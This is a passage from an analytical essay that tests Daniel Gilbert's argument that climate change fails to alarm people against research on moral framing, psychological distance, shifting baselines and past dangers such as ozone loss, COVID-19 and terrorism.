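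The American averages and spreads also allow a rough estimate of how many people gave each answer. In the liver story, about 55 percent saw no moral difference between the two ways of cheating Mr Y, about 30 percent thought the direct way was worse, and about 15 percent thought the indirect way was worse. In the zoo story, about 40 percent saw no difference. People treat indirect harm more leniently on average, but many don't.

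The liver story is a poor model of emitting carbon because X wants Mr Y to lose the liver whichever method he picks, and raising everyone else's score is only an indirect way to make that happen. The zoo story is closer, because the zookeeper who poisons the parasite has no wish to lose the five species. But he acts alone and knows exactly what will die, whereas a commuter adds a tiny amount to a harm that billions of people cause together and can't name anyone who suffers because of her. These differences would probably make her conduct look even less wrong than his. Her conduct looks worse in one respect, since he saves most of the zoo's species and she only gets a trip to work.

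Participants compared two wrongs, so their answers don't show how wrong they thought either one was. Someone could strongly condemn both of X's methods while thinking one slightly worse. Gilbert's argument requires that by-product harm arouse very little moral feeling, and a modest difference between two wrongs doesn't show that.

The discount can be larger when a moral tradition builds it into its rules. The researchers cite an old example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett about Catholic hospitals that refused to perform abortions. Some would still remove the womb of a pregnant woman whose life was in danger, which killed the fetus and left her infertile. They accepted this worse result because the death of the fetus was a side effect.

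### Why emissions make a weak moral signal

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff gave a fuller account in a 2012 article, *Climate Change and Moral Judgement*. They argued that climate change registers only weakly with the human moral judgement system and listed six reasons.

Two of their reasons are close to Gilbert's. Nobody sets out to warm the planet, and the victims mostly live far away or in the future. The other four go beyond his essay:

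- Climate change is abstract and complicated, so people have to reason their way to a moral verdict on it, whereas they feel at once that cruelty is wrong.
- Most people in rich countries contribute to it, and people who feel accused look for reasons to think that they have done nothing wrong.
- Uncertain forecasts leave room for people to hope that things will turn out fine.
- Campaigners mostly talk about harm and fairness, which appeal less to conservatives than to liberals.

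Markowitz and Shariff drew this list from research on many topics and did not measure how much each reason contributes. The point about guilt causes the most trouble for Gilbert's argument because it implies that a message could make climate change a moral matter and still fail to move people, who would focus on defending themselves.

### Changing the moral description

If offence depends on how people see a thing, a new description should be able to create it. Gilbert gave Santos the example of Texas, which had a litter problem in the 1980s. Studies traced much of it to men between 18 and 32 throwing rubbish out of pickup trucks. The state adopted the slogan "Don't mess with Texas", which turned littering into an affront to a place these men were proud of. Gilbert says litter fell by 72 percent, but he gives no source for the figure, and other changes over the same period could have contributed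 to the fall. It is still a plausible case of people learning to take offence at by-product harm, since drivers litter to get rid of their rubbish and no ancient moral rule deals specifically with roadside litter.

Litter is easier to moralise than carbon, though, because people can see it and can often see who dropped it. Feinberg and Willer tried something similar with the environment in general. They thought conservatives might care less about it than liberals because campaigners used the wrong moral language. Coders rated 51 online videos about the environment for the five moral concerns, on a scale from 0 to 6. Harm scored highest, at 3.66, and purity lowest, at 2.21. The pattern was similar in 232 newspaper opinion pieces, where harm scored 2.47 and purity 1.24.

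Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 Americans to read one of three texts. The first described the destruction people were causing to the environment and urged readers to care for it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. The second described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to purify it, with pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of garbage. The third was a history of neckties. After reading, participants answered questions about their emotions, their environmental attitudes, their support for environmental laws and their belief in global warming.

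Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than conservatives who read the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their belief in global warming was higher by similar amounts, 0.64 and 0.42. Their support for environmental laws was 0.56 points higher than after the harm text and 0.29 points higher than after the necktie text, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Liberals' environmental attitudes didn't differ significantly between the texts. Disgust accounted for part of the effect, roughly as Gilbert would predict.

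The "conservatives" in these results were barely conservative. Because the sample leaned liberal, people one standard deviation to the right of its average scored only about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Participants also answered immediately after reading, and saying that one supports a law takes much less commitment than joining the millions of protesters Gilbert imagines.

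The emotion ratings raise a different problem for Gilbert. Average disgust was 3.33 after the purity text, 2.79 after the harm text and 0.80 after the necktie text. People who had looked at a dead reef and a drought reported nearly as much disgust as people who had looked at filth. Gilbert writes that global warming doesn't make people feel nauseated or angry, but pictures of damage like this apparently do disgust them. The harm text also blamed humans for the destruction, so the blame may have disgusted people as much as the damage did.

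Later researchers have had mixed results. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 705 American adults read either a short message based on loyalty, authority or purity, or one that simply asked them to protect the environment. They then said how likely they were to do things such as composting and using reusable bags, and whether they wanted more information.

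None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. After the plain message, each step towards the conservative end of the seven-point political scale went with a drop of 0.15 in people's intentions, also measured on a seven-point scale. The purity message made this drop an estimated 0.03 larger, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 larger to 0.08 smaller. Even at the most favourable end of that interval, the message would have removed only about half of the gap.

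Kim and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment exactly. They compared a purity message with a plain appeal to protect the environment. They had no harm message to compare it with, and that comparison gave Feinberg and Willer their largest differences. They also asked about household habits instead of attitudes and laws. Their purity message was mild, and only 64 percent of people in a pilot study matched it to a description of purity. It may have used the language of purity without making anyone feel disgust, and Gilbert's claim is about the feeling. Kim and colleagues also cite a Turkish study that reproduced the purity effect and an unpublished study that failed to reproduce related work. Their larger, preregistered null result is a good reason to expect less from purity than the 2013 paper suggests, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a more disgusting message.

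### Whether "us" can be the villain

In a July 2006 letter replying to Gilbert's essay, a reader objected that global warming does have a villain, and it is us. If so, climate change failed to offend only because people did not see who was responsible, and Gilbert was wrong to treat the lack of offence as a property of climate change itself. Campaigners have since made the accusation more specific, describing climate change as an injustice by rich countries against poor ones that emitted little or, in Greta Thunberg's version, by older people against younger ones.

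Gilbert could reasonably reply that someone can accept by reasoning that we are the villain and still feel little. Outrage normally has a target, and it is hard for someone to feel outraged at a group that includes herself, her family and most of her friends. She is more likely to feel guilt, and Markowitz and Shariff give reasons to think she will argue her way out of it. In the podcast, Gilbert also doubted that it helps to name the head of Exxon as the villain, and guessed that most of the public doesn't believe there is any one evil person whose removal would put everything right.

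Some evidence suggests that people can be offended by ordinary environmental conduct. In another of Feinberg and Willer's experiments, 187 people read about a man's average day and rated how moral he was from 1 to 6. The versions differed only in what he did with his plastic water bottle after lunch. Liberal participants gave him 4.31 when the story didn't mention the bottle, 4.54 when he recycled it and 3.59 when he threw it away. Throwing away one bottle therefore lowered his rating by about 0.7 of a point, even though it harmed nobody in particular. People have been recycling plastic for only a few decades, which suggests that a moral rule about it can form quickly and without biological evolution.

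More conservative participants rated him about the same in every version, so only part of the audience recognised the villain in the reader's letter. This is a serious limit because Feinberg and Willer also review evidence that people who hold a view as a moral conviction are sure it is correct and react viscerally when others challenge it. Making an issue moral can thus mobilise its supporters while hardening its opponents. If part of the audience takes "we are the villain" to mean "you are the villain", the accusation may add to the political division over climate change.

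Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, tested how much a message's effect depends on matching it to the person. Their preprint reports three experiments with 3,455 people. The researchers asked participants which moral values they held instead of inferring those values from their politics. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policy, among other outcomes, across the political spectrum. But messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

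This makes purity a risky choice for a public campaign, because campaigners can't ask each listener what he values. Reinero and colleagues found that care and compassion was the top value of most liberals and most conservatives, so the safest choice is the appeal to harm and care that campaigners were already making. Moral language can raise concern a little, but nothing in these experiments suggests that better wording would produce the outrage Gilbert imagines over kittens.

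## Whether distant and slow dangers go unnoticed

Gilbert's other two features, imminence and abruptness, concern when the harm comes and how fast it grows. His thought experiment of sending President Bush to 2056 changes both at once, so telling them apart requires other cases.

An asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years is abrupt but not imminent. In Miami Beach, the sea is already rising, but slowly. Gilbert told Chang that people would have been outraged if the city had flooded completely thirty years earlier. With another inch of water every year, he said, they build higher roads and get used to it.

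The asteroid has no enemy behind it, breaks no moral rule and is decades away, so it has only one of the four features. Yet if astronomers were certain of the date, governments would very probably spend a lot on deflecting it. This is a guess, like Gilbert's about kittens, but if it is right, a distant date isn't enough to keep people calm. Climate change has no single date and leaves more room to hope that the forecasts are wrong.

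Premise 4 does not take dates into account, since the expected harm is the same whether the asteroid arrives next week or in fifty years. The date still matters for deciding when to act. If the asteroid is fifty years away and deflecting it takes twenty, people can wait thirty years but no longer. Staying calm about a distant danger is therefore reasonable when the remedy is quick, but it is a mistake with climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted today will go on warming the planet for centuries.

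### Whether climate change seems far away

Psychological distance is the sense that something is far from oneself, from here, or from now. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper about hikers affected by wildfires, lists four kinds: distance in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between the real and the merely possible. A flood can seem remote because it will happen in 2080, in another country, or to other kinds of people, or because it may never happen. Gilbert's remark that people see warming as a threat to their futures and not their afternoons concerns only distance in time.

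Many researchers and campaigners think that climate change seems distant in all these ways and that this stops people from acting. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and disagreed. They concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by, that people who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer doesn't reliably make people do more.

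Their first conclusion rests on 27 opinion polls. In 12 of them, a consistent majority thought climate change was already occurring, or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area, according to Reynolds's account of the review for the British Psychological Society, *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (2024). In one poll, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents thought it was affecting their everyday lives. *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), a UNSW article by the psychologist Ben Newell, reports that in 1997, nine years before Gilbert wrote his essay, almost half of American respondents thought climate change had already begun.

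This is a serious problem for premise 2, but the polls don't settle it. A person can believe that climate change has begun without feeling that it threatens her. The answers also depend heavily on the question. In a British poll that Reynolds describes, only 21 percent thought climate change had already affected them significantly. Someone who has noticed milder winters could truthfully say that climate change affects her everyday life, but a mild winter doesn't alarm her as a baseball coming at her face would. People also tend to expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, and according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, this bias has persisted in the United States even though communities across the country have suffered its effects. The polls therefore count strongly against the idea that people see climate change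 as a problem for the distant future, but less strongly against the idea that they see it as someone else's problem.

If distance kept people from acting, those who saw climate change as closer should do more. Some studies find this, but others find no relationship, and a few find the reverse. Reynolds describes people who expected serious consequences for society but only mild ones for themselves, and still strongly supported climate policies, particularly when they thought developing countries would suffer. They apparently wanted action for other people's sake, a motive Gilbert's account of imminence leaves out.

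### Trying to bring it closer

Experiments are a better test because researchers can change how distant climate change seems and measure the effect. The Groningen review covered 30 such studies and found very little evidence that these changes led to more climate action. For example, UNSW reports that environmental intentions didn't differ between people shown videos about local effects of climate change and people shown videos about distant ones.

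The largest experiment on the question came a year later. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. The one that aimed to make climate change feel closer raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than any of the others. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points.

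*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites these results as evidence that distance still matters, and treats the letter as a way to reduce the distance between oneself and other people. This interpretation is reasonable but limited. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so messages had little room to raise it, and they had larger effects on people who were unsure.

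Belief that climate change is a serious threat is only stated alarm, but the experiment also measured something closer to action. Participants could do up to eight pages of dull number-checking, and each page they completed paid for a real tree. None of the eleven messages led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and the message about distance seems to have led them to plant fewer.

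People may have planted fewer trees out of impatience more than indifference. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may have wanted to leave. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five of the eleven messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the one about distance wasn't among them. At best, then, making climate change feel closer slightly changes what people say about it.

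### Gilbert's farmers

Gilbert told Chang that farmers with ruined crops were up in arms "exactly as the theory predicts". Their reaction can support the theory only if some other observation would count against it.

The most direct sign that extreme weather fails to alarm people would be if those who have suffered from it were no more alarmed than similar people who haven't. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a link in 68 countries. It compared the estimated share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather over recent decades with support for five climate policies among 71,922 people. Exposure to droughts, heatwaves, river floods, tropical cyclones and European winter storms didn't predict support. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires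 and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both links disappeared when the researchers took account of a country's land area and its general belief in climate change.

People's belief that climate change had made extreme weather in their country worse did predict their support for climate policies. People may need to connect a flood with climate change before it changes their politics. Cologna and colleagues point out that it could also work the other way, since people who already support climate policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood.

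This is weaker evidence against Gilbert than it looks, because the researchers knew only which country a person lived in. They would have treated a Spanish farmer who lost his harvest and a Spanish accountant who didn't notice the drought as equally exposed to it. Almost every population had also been exposed to heatwaves, which makes it hard to compare people who have experienced them with people who haven't.

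Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, measured exposure closer to the individual level, using weather records for each participant's county. They gave 1,451 Americans a series of choices between two options, each with a cash bonus and an amount of carbon emissions. The choices had real effects on emissions because the researchers traded emission certificates according to what people chose. Participants had to hold the cursor over a box to see each number, so the researchers could measure how long they looked at the carbon and how long at the money.

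People in counties with extreme weather in the previous 30 days didn't pay more attention to the carbon information, and the result was the same for periods of up to a year. Democrats looked at the carbon information for longer than Republicans and made more choices that favoured the climate. So did people who blamed climate change for extreme weather. Among those who blamed it most strongly, people in counties with recent extreme weather paid slightly less attention to the carbon information, the opposite of what Gilbert would expect.

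A county is still much bigger than a farm, and many of these people probably watched a storm pass without losing anything. Some evidence suggests that severe losses do matter. Cologna and colleagues cite a study in which 45 percent of Australian adults who had directly experienced wildfires increased their climate activism. Wyss and colleagues cite one in which exposure to wildfires increased support for climate-related ballot measures, but only in areas that vote Democratic.

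Gilbert could also reply that a farmer who blames bad luck for a drought doesn't face climate change as an imminent threat. He sees the drought as the threat and may be very alarmed by it. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the theory can explain. Imminence would explain why he fears for his crops, but whether he connected that fear to emissions would depend on his beliefs and politics.

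Even a farmer who blames climate change for a drought has little reason to respond by cutting emissions. Gilbert describes the brain as a "get-out-of-the-way machine", and a farmer gets out of the way of a drought by irrigating, buying insurance or selling up. None of this slows global warming, but a carbon tax wouldn't save this year's harvest. Miami Beach responded in the same way when it raised its roads. The people climate change hurts first may respond strongly and still do nothing about its cause.

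A fair test would follow the same people before and after a flood, along with similar people nearby whose homes stayed dry, and measure their fear, stated worry and votes separately. If the flooded people's fear didn't rise, that would cast serious doubt on premise 1. If their fear rose but their votes didn't change, the result would be consistent with premise 1 but would remove much of the support for premise 3.

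Gilbert's argument also depends on his claim that the farmers are "a very small minority", because otherwise an imminent threat would be leaving many people calm. But 21 percent of people in the British poll felt significantly affected, which is low compared with other polls but far more than a very small minority.

### Failing to notice and getting used to it

Gilbert's two everyday examples of slow change illustrate different things. The first, in which a refrigerator's hum rises in pitch over several weeks and nobody notices, is about perception. People compare a sound with what they heard recently, and each day's change is too small to hear.

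In Gilbert's second example, Los Angeles traffic gets much worse over decades and people put up with it. They do notice, since Gilbert writes that they grumble. He thinks they tolerate the traffic because it got worse slowly, and that they would have shut down the city if it had happened in one day. This is a claim about what people accept, and it doesn't follow from his claim about the hum.

People also have good reasons to object more to a sudden change. If traffic doubled overnight, people who had bought houses an hour from work would live two hours from work. When it doubles over thirty years, people can move, change jobs or travel earlier. The sudden change does more damage, so some of the extra anger would be justified even by Gilbert's own standard.

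Slow change can leave people calm because they don't notice it, because they have come to think of it as normal, or because they have adapted and it hurts them less. Their calm would be a mistake only in the first two cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure both whether people still find a change unusual and whether it still bothers them.

### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

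Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, tested whether people who had already lived through several unusual years still remarked on unusual weather. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million users in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since that decade, so the researchers could compare people with different recent experience of unusual weather.

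In one study, people posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this faded after about five years of similar temperatures. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal comes from the weather of two to eight years ago, with years two to four counting most. This is a shifting baseline, in which people's sense of normal moves with the change and hides it.

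The researchers then checked whether people had adapted. They used software to rate how positive or negative the language was in posts that didn't mention weather. Very cold weeks in cold seasons, and very hot and humid weeks in hot ones, made the language more negative. People stopped remarking on the weather, but its effect on their mood didn't fade, even after five to ten years of unusual temperatures.

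The study of weather posts by Moore and colleagues is probably the best evidence for Gilbert's fourth feature, but posts measure what people find worth mentioning, and someone can worry about the heat without posting about it every summer. The clearest results came from unusually cold weeks. Hot weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but those estimates were less precise and depended on looking only at humid places. Moore and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to average temperatures, and that people may not get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods in the same way.

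The study also tested something slightly different from Gilbert's refrigerator example. It estimated what happens when a place is, say, three degrees colder than it used to be for several years in a row, and found that people stop mentioning even such a large, lasting change. If the same holds for other changes, even a sudden one gets people's attention for only a few years. Los Angeles might have rioted over traffic that doubled in a day, but by this measure the new traffic would have seemed normal five years later.

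### The arithmetic of a moving normal

A simple model shows how much warming a shifting baseline can hide. Suppose the temperature rises steadily by r degrees a year, and people think of normal as the average of the last N years. Last year was r degrees cooler than this year, the year before was 2r cooler, and so on back to N years ago, which was Nr cooler. The felt anomaly, meaning the gap between this year and normal, is the average of these differences:

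felt anomaly = r × (1 + 2 + … + N) / N = r(N + 1) / 2

If temperatures rise 0.02 degrees a year and each remembered year counts equally, someone with a five-year memory feels an anomaly of 0.02 × 6 / 2 = 0.06 degrees. With a thirty-year memory, the anomaly is 0.02 × 31 / 2 = 0.31 degrees. The table compares these with the anomalies for the range of memory lengths that Moore and colleagues estimated, and for someone who never updates their idea of normal.

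| What people treat as normal | Felt anomaly after 50 years of warming at 0.02 degrees a year |
|---|---|
| Average of the last 5 years | 0.06 degrees |
| Average of the years from 2 to 8 years ago | 0.10 degrees |
| Average of the last 30 years | 0.31 degrees |
| The temperature when the warming began | 1.00 degree |

The felt anomaly grows only if the warming speeds up. In the first three rows, it would be the same after fifty more years, even though the planet would be another degree warmer. The same arithmetic applies to any steady change that people judge against recent years, including a gradual loss of work to AI.

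Ordinary year-to-year variation in temperature easily hides a change of a few hundredths of a degree. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of this century's American climate under very high emissions. Even with that much warming, people would find a year cooler than they expected about 26 percent of the time.

The model also shows that abrupt warming concentrates surprise in a few years without increasing the total. Suppose the temperature jumps by one degree in a single year and then stays there. Someone with a five-year memory feels an anomaly of 1.0 degree in the first year, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and then nothing, for a total of 3.0. If the same rise takes fifty years, the person feels an anomaly of about 0.06 degrees each year, which also adds up to 3.0 once the beginning and end of the warming are included.

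A shifting baseline alone doesn't explain why slow change fails to alarm people. If alarm grew in proportion to the felt anomaly, and each year's alarm added to the pressure for action, slow and sudden warming would eventually have the same effect. Gilbert's argument also requires that people ignore anomalies below a certain size. This is plausible, since people can't distinguish a difference of 0.06 degrees from ordinary weather, but it means his claim depends on how small each year's change is compared with the usual variation. A slow change in something that normally never varies could be easy to notice.

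Besides feeling the weather, people learn about the climate from newspapers that report record years and from scientists' charts that compare today with the nineteenth century. Those who trust these sources have a fixed baseline that doesn't depend on their own memory, which may be why so many people tell pollsters that the climate is changing.

### A lake that stops freezing

If people miss gradual change, it should help to show them the same change in a form that looks sudden. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skated on the lake during the winter holidays. Half of the participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers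 matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). The average was 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures and 7.5 for people who saw the lake record. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did, though they had not seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, gives an effect size of Cohen's *d* = 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54.

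Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake record creates an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment, they showed 398 people graphs of data generated with a constant rate of change and asked whether the pattern clearly shifted at any point. Of those who saw a lake record, 73 percent thought it did, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher, at 7.65 compared with 6.7 for everyone else.

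A statistical model made the same mistake. The researchers used it to calculate, for each year in a record, how likely it was that the data before and after that year came from different patterns. The lake records produced sharper apparent breaks than the temperature records. Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so the model could treat a slow rise as part of the usual variation. When the researchers set the assumed variation far below its real level, the model found sharper breaks in the temperatures too. The illusion may therefore come from the yes-or-no format rather than from a weakness specific to human brains.

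This study comes closest, among the evidence on abruptness, to changing one of Gilbert's features while keeping the danger the same. It suggests that abruptness makes a danger look more serious, but the effect is under one point on a ten-point scale. People who saw a plain temperature graph still gave the town 6.6, so the gradual version did not go unnoticed.

Part of the effect may come from emotion rather than abruptness, because losing a frozen lake to skate on may upset people more than seeing a number go up. To check this, the researchers gave another 200 people the same yes-or-no graphs, labelling some "Froze" and "Did not Freeze" and others "Above 29° F" and "Below 29° F". The more emotional labels explained part of the effect when the trend was hard to see, but made little difference when it was clear.

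Liu and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with 247 people, using records from five real lakes. The ratings were 7.76 for lake records and 6.71 for temperatures. They chose the five lakes with the strongest trends, so records from a typical lake would probably be less persuasive.

The graph also showed both groups eighty years at once, so they could compare the latest winters with those of 1939 without relying on memory. People in a real town see one winter at a time, and Liu and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether they would get used to a lake that had stopped freezing. If they adjust as quickly as Moore and colleagues found people do with temperatures, the first winter without ice would be widely discussed, but within a decade an unfrozen lake in January would seem ordinary.

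## Dangers without an enemy that did cause alarm

The lake studies changed one feature of a small, mostly invented danger and found a small difference. Real dangers have led to treaties, bans and national shutdowns, so they can be used as a blunter test of whether alarm requires an intentional enemy and whether an enemy is enough to cause it.

| | Alarm | Little alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant the harm | Al-Qaeda after September 2001 | Al-Qaeda before September 2001 |
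| Nobody meant the harm | Ozone loss, in the United States in the 1970s; COVID-19 from March 2020; nuclear accidents | Ozone loss, in most of Europe in the 1970s |

Both columns of the first row concern al-Qaeda, and both columns of the second row concern ozone loss. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans before and after 2001, and nobody on either side of the Atlantic wanted to damage the ozone layer. Something other than intention must explain why people reacted so differently to each danger.

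### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift slowly upwards and destroy this ozone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts seven similarities between this danger and climate change. In both cases, for example, ordinary technology in many countries releases gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, rich countries have done most of the damage, and later generations face more of the risk.

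In 1974, ozone loss lacked the four features that Gilbert says make a threat alarming, about as completely as climate change does. People who used hairspray did not intend to give anyone cancer, and no society had a moral rule about propellants. Scientists had not yet observed any damage, and they expected it to build up slowly. Yet according to Sunstein, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate chemicals that could damage the ozone layer in 1977, and the agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential products the next year. Congress and the agency acted even though a senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

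Sunstein says consumers responded because skin cancer is easy to picture and because they gave up very little by not buying spray cans. Even mild concern can change a purchase that hardly matters, so the fall in demand is good evidence that people acted on their alarm but weaker evidence that they felt much fear.

The public in most European countries was relatively indifferent to the same gases, and governments there settled for voluntary codes. Sunstein explains the governments' choice mainly by money, since CFC exports mattered a lot to Britain and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Money explains the indifference of ordinary Europeans less well. Intense media coverage in the United States probably accounts for some of the difference between the American and European publics.

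In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. The decline had built up over years, but the public learned of it all at once, so it seemed abrupt, much like the records of the frozen lake. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth* reports that in November 1986 CBS told viewers about a study predicting 800,000 American cancer deaths over the next 88 years.

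The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), called the ozone hole a "hot crisis", meaning that people saw an immediate and concrete risk to their everyday lives. He also thought that familiar images helped people to understand it, and Vice gives the example of the ozone layer as a shield. Someone defending Gilbert could say that a shield implies an attacker, so the image supplied the missing enemy. But the attacker would have been sunlight, which Americans went to the beach to enjoy and are unlikely to have seen as malicious.

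In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action to protect the ozone layer. That September, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified it and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent.

Writers disagree about how much public alarm contributed to the treaty. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, it contributed little. In an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone loss ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. Leading newspapers published very few stories about it between 1977 and 1985.

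The poll came several months after countries signed the treaty, so some people may have thought governments had the problem under control. The years of little newspaper coverage also fall between the American aerosol ban and the discovery of the ozone hole, and leave out the mid-1970s, when Americans were giving up their sprays. Even so, public fear probably wasn't the main reason for the treaty. Sunstein gives much of the credit to a study by Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which estimated that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Industry's work on substitutes, one of which DuPont had patented in 1980, also helped.

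The treaty therefore fits Gilbert's concession in Athens that people can, with deliberate effort, respond to threats that lack the four features. The consumers who stopped buying hairspray in the 1970s are a bigger problem for his argument, because nobody made them stop and they had no cost-benefit study to persuade them.

### COVID-19

According to Fox 2 Detroit's *Nationwide survey shows 94% of Americans avoiding large groups*, stay-at-home orders covered 90 percent of the American population by early April 2020, and the measures against COVID-19 had put more than ten million people out of work. Many people supported such restrictions. Pew Research Center's *Broad public support for travel restrictions, business closures to combat outbreak* (2020) reports that two-thirds of adults, including majorities in every major demographic and partisan group, called the outbreak a significant crisis.

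COVID-19 had two of the four features that Gilbert says make a threat alarming. It was imminent, and it spread from a few known American cases to hundreds of thousands within weeks. It had no enemy behind it, and people were offended mainly by the conduct of others, such as neighbours who held parties.

Alarm about COVID-19 grew as the disease came closer. The share of Americans who were very or extremely worried that they or a relative would catch it rose from 22 percent in February to 31 percent in mid-March and half in April. Pew Research Center (2020) found that the share who saw the outbreak as a major threat to the population's health rose from 47 to 66 percent in less than two weeks. The danger was also growing, so the rise in alarm fits both Gilbert's claim about imminence and his view that alarm should follow expected harm. The virus never had any intentions, so intention can't explain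 the rise.

Gilbert uses influenza as an example of a danger that fails to alarm people because no one intends it. But Langer Research, which ran polls for ABC News and the Washington Post, found that 52 percent of Americans worried about swine flu in their immediate family in October 2009, compared with 69 percent for the coronavirus in 2020. Swine flu is a kind of influenza, and the 2009 strain killed fewer Americans than influenza does in most winters. People didn't know this at the time, and a new strain might have been far worse. This worry suggests that people are calm about ordinary influenza largely because they are used to it.

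In a Pew survey in March 2020, about 80 percent of Americans called the spread of infectious disease a major threat, making it the top threat on a list that also included terrorism, according to VOV World (2020). Some people saw an enemy behind COVID-19. President Trump called it "the Chinese virus", and some Americans thought that someone had made it on purpose in a laboratory. These beliefs may have added to their alarm, but alarm was far too widespread to depend on them.

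### Nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, and the governor advised only pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left anyway. Nobody had meant the accident to happen, but the danger to people living nearby was imminent. Like Gilbert's tanker spill, the accident was sudden and people could hold someone responsible for it. Many blamed the company and its regulators.

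Imminence is a less convincing explanation for Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked a nuclear power station in Japan. The German government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before. Within days of the accident it shut down the oldest ones, and that summer parliament voted to close them all, although Germany faces no comparable tsunami risk and lies thousands of miles from Fukushima. The nuclear accident prompted this change, not the tsunami, even though the tsunami killed about 18,000 people and the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

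Some of this reaction was reasonable. Many Germans took the accident as evidence that even a rich country with skilled engineers could lose control of a reactor, which was relevant to their own safety in a way that a tsunami was not. But the German case also shows that a sudden accident far away can lead people to respond to a danger at home, even when there is no enemy in either place.

### Al-Qaeda before September 2001

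Before September 2001, al-Qaeda had more of the four features than any of these dangers. Its leaders wanted to kill Americans and had said so publicly. Its bombings were abrupt, and most Americans who heard about them thought they were wrong. It bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, and in October 2000 it attacked the destroyer USS Cole off Yemen, killing 17 sailors. It lacked imminence, since its recent successful attacks had all been far from most Americans' homes.

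According to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010), under half a percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem in a poll on 7–10 September 2001. In October, 46 percent did, the highest figure Gallup had ever recorded for terrorism.

Asking people to name the most important problem makes them look calmer than they were, because someone who worries about terrorism may worry more about the economy. In August 2010 only 1 percent named terrorism, but 75 percent said it was extremely or very important to their vote.

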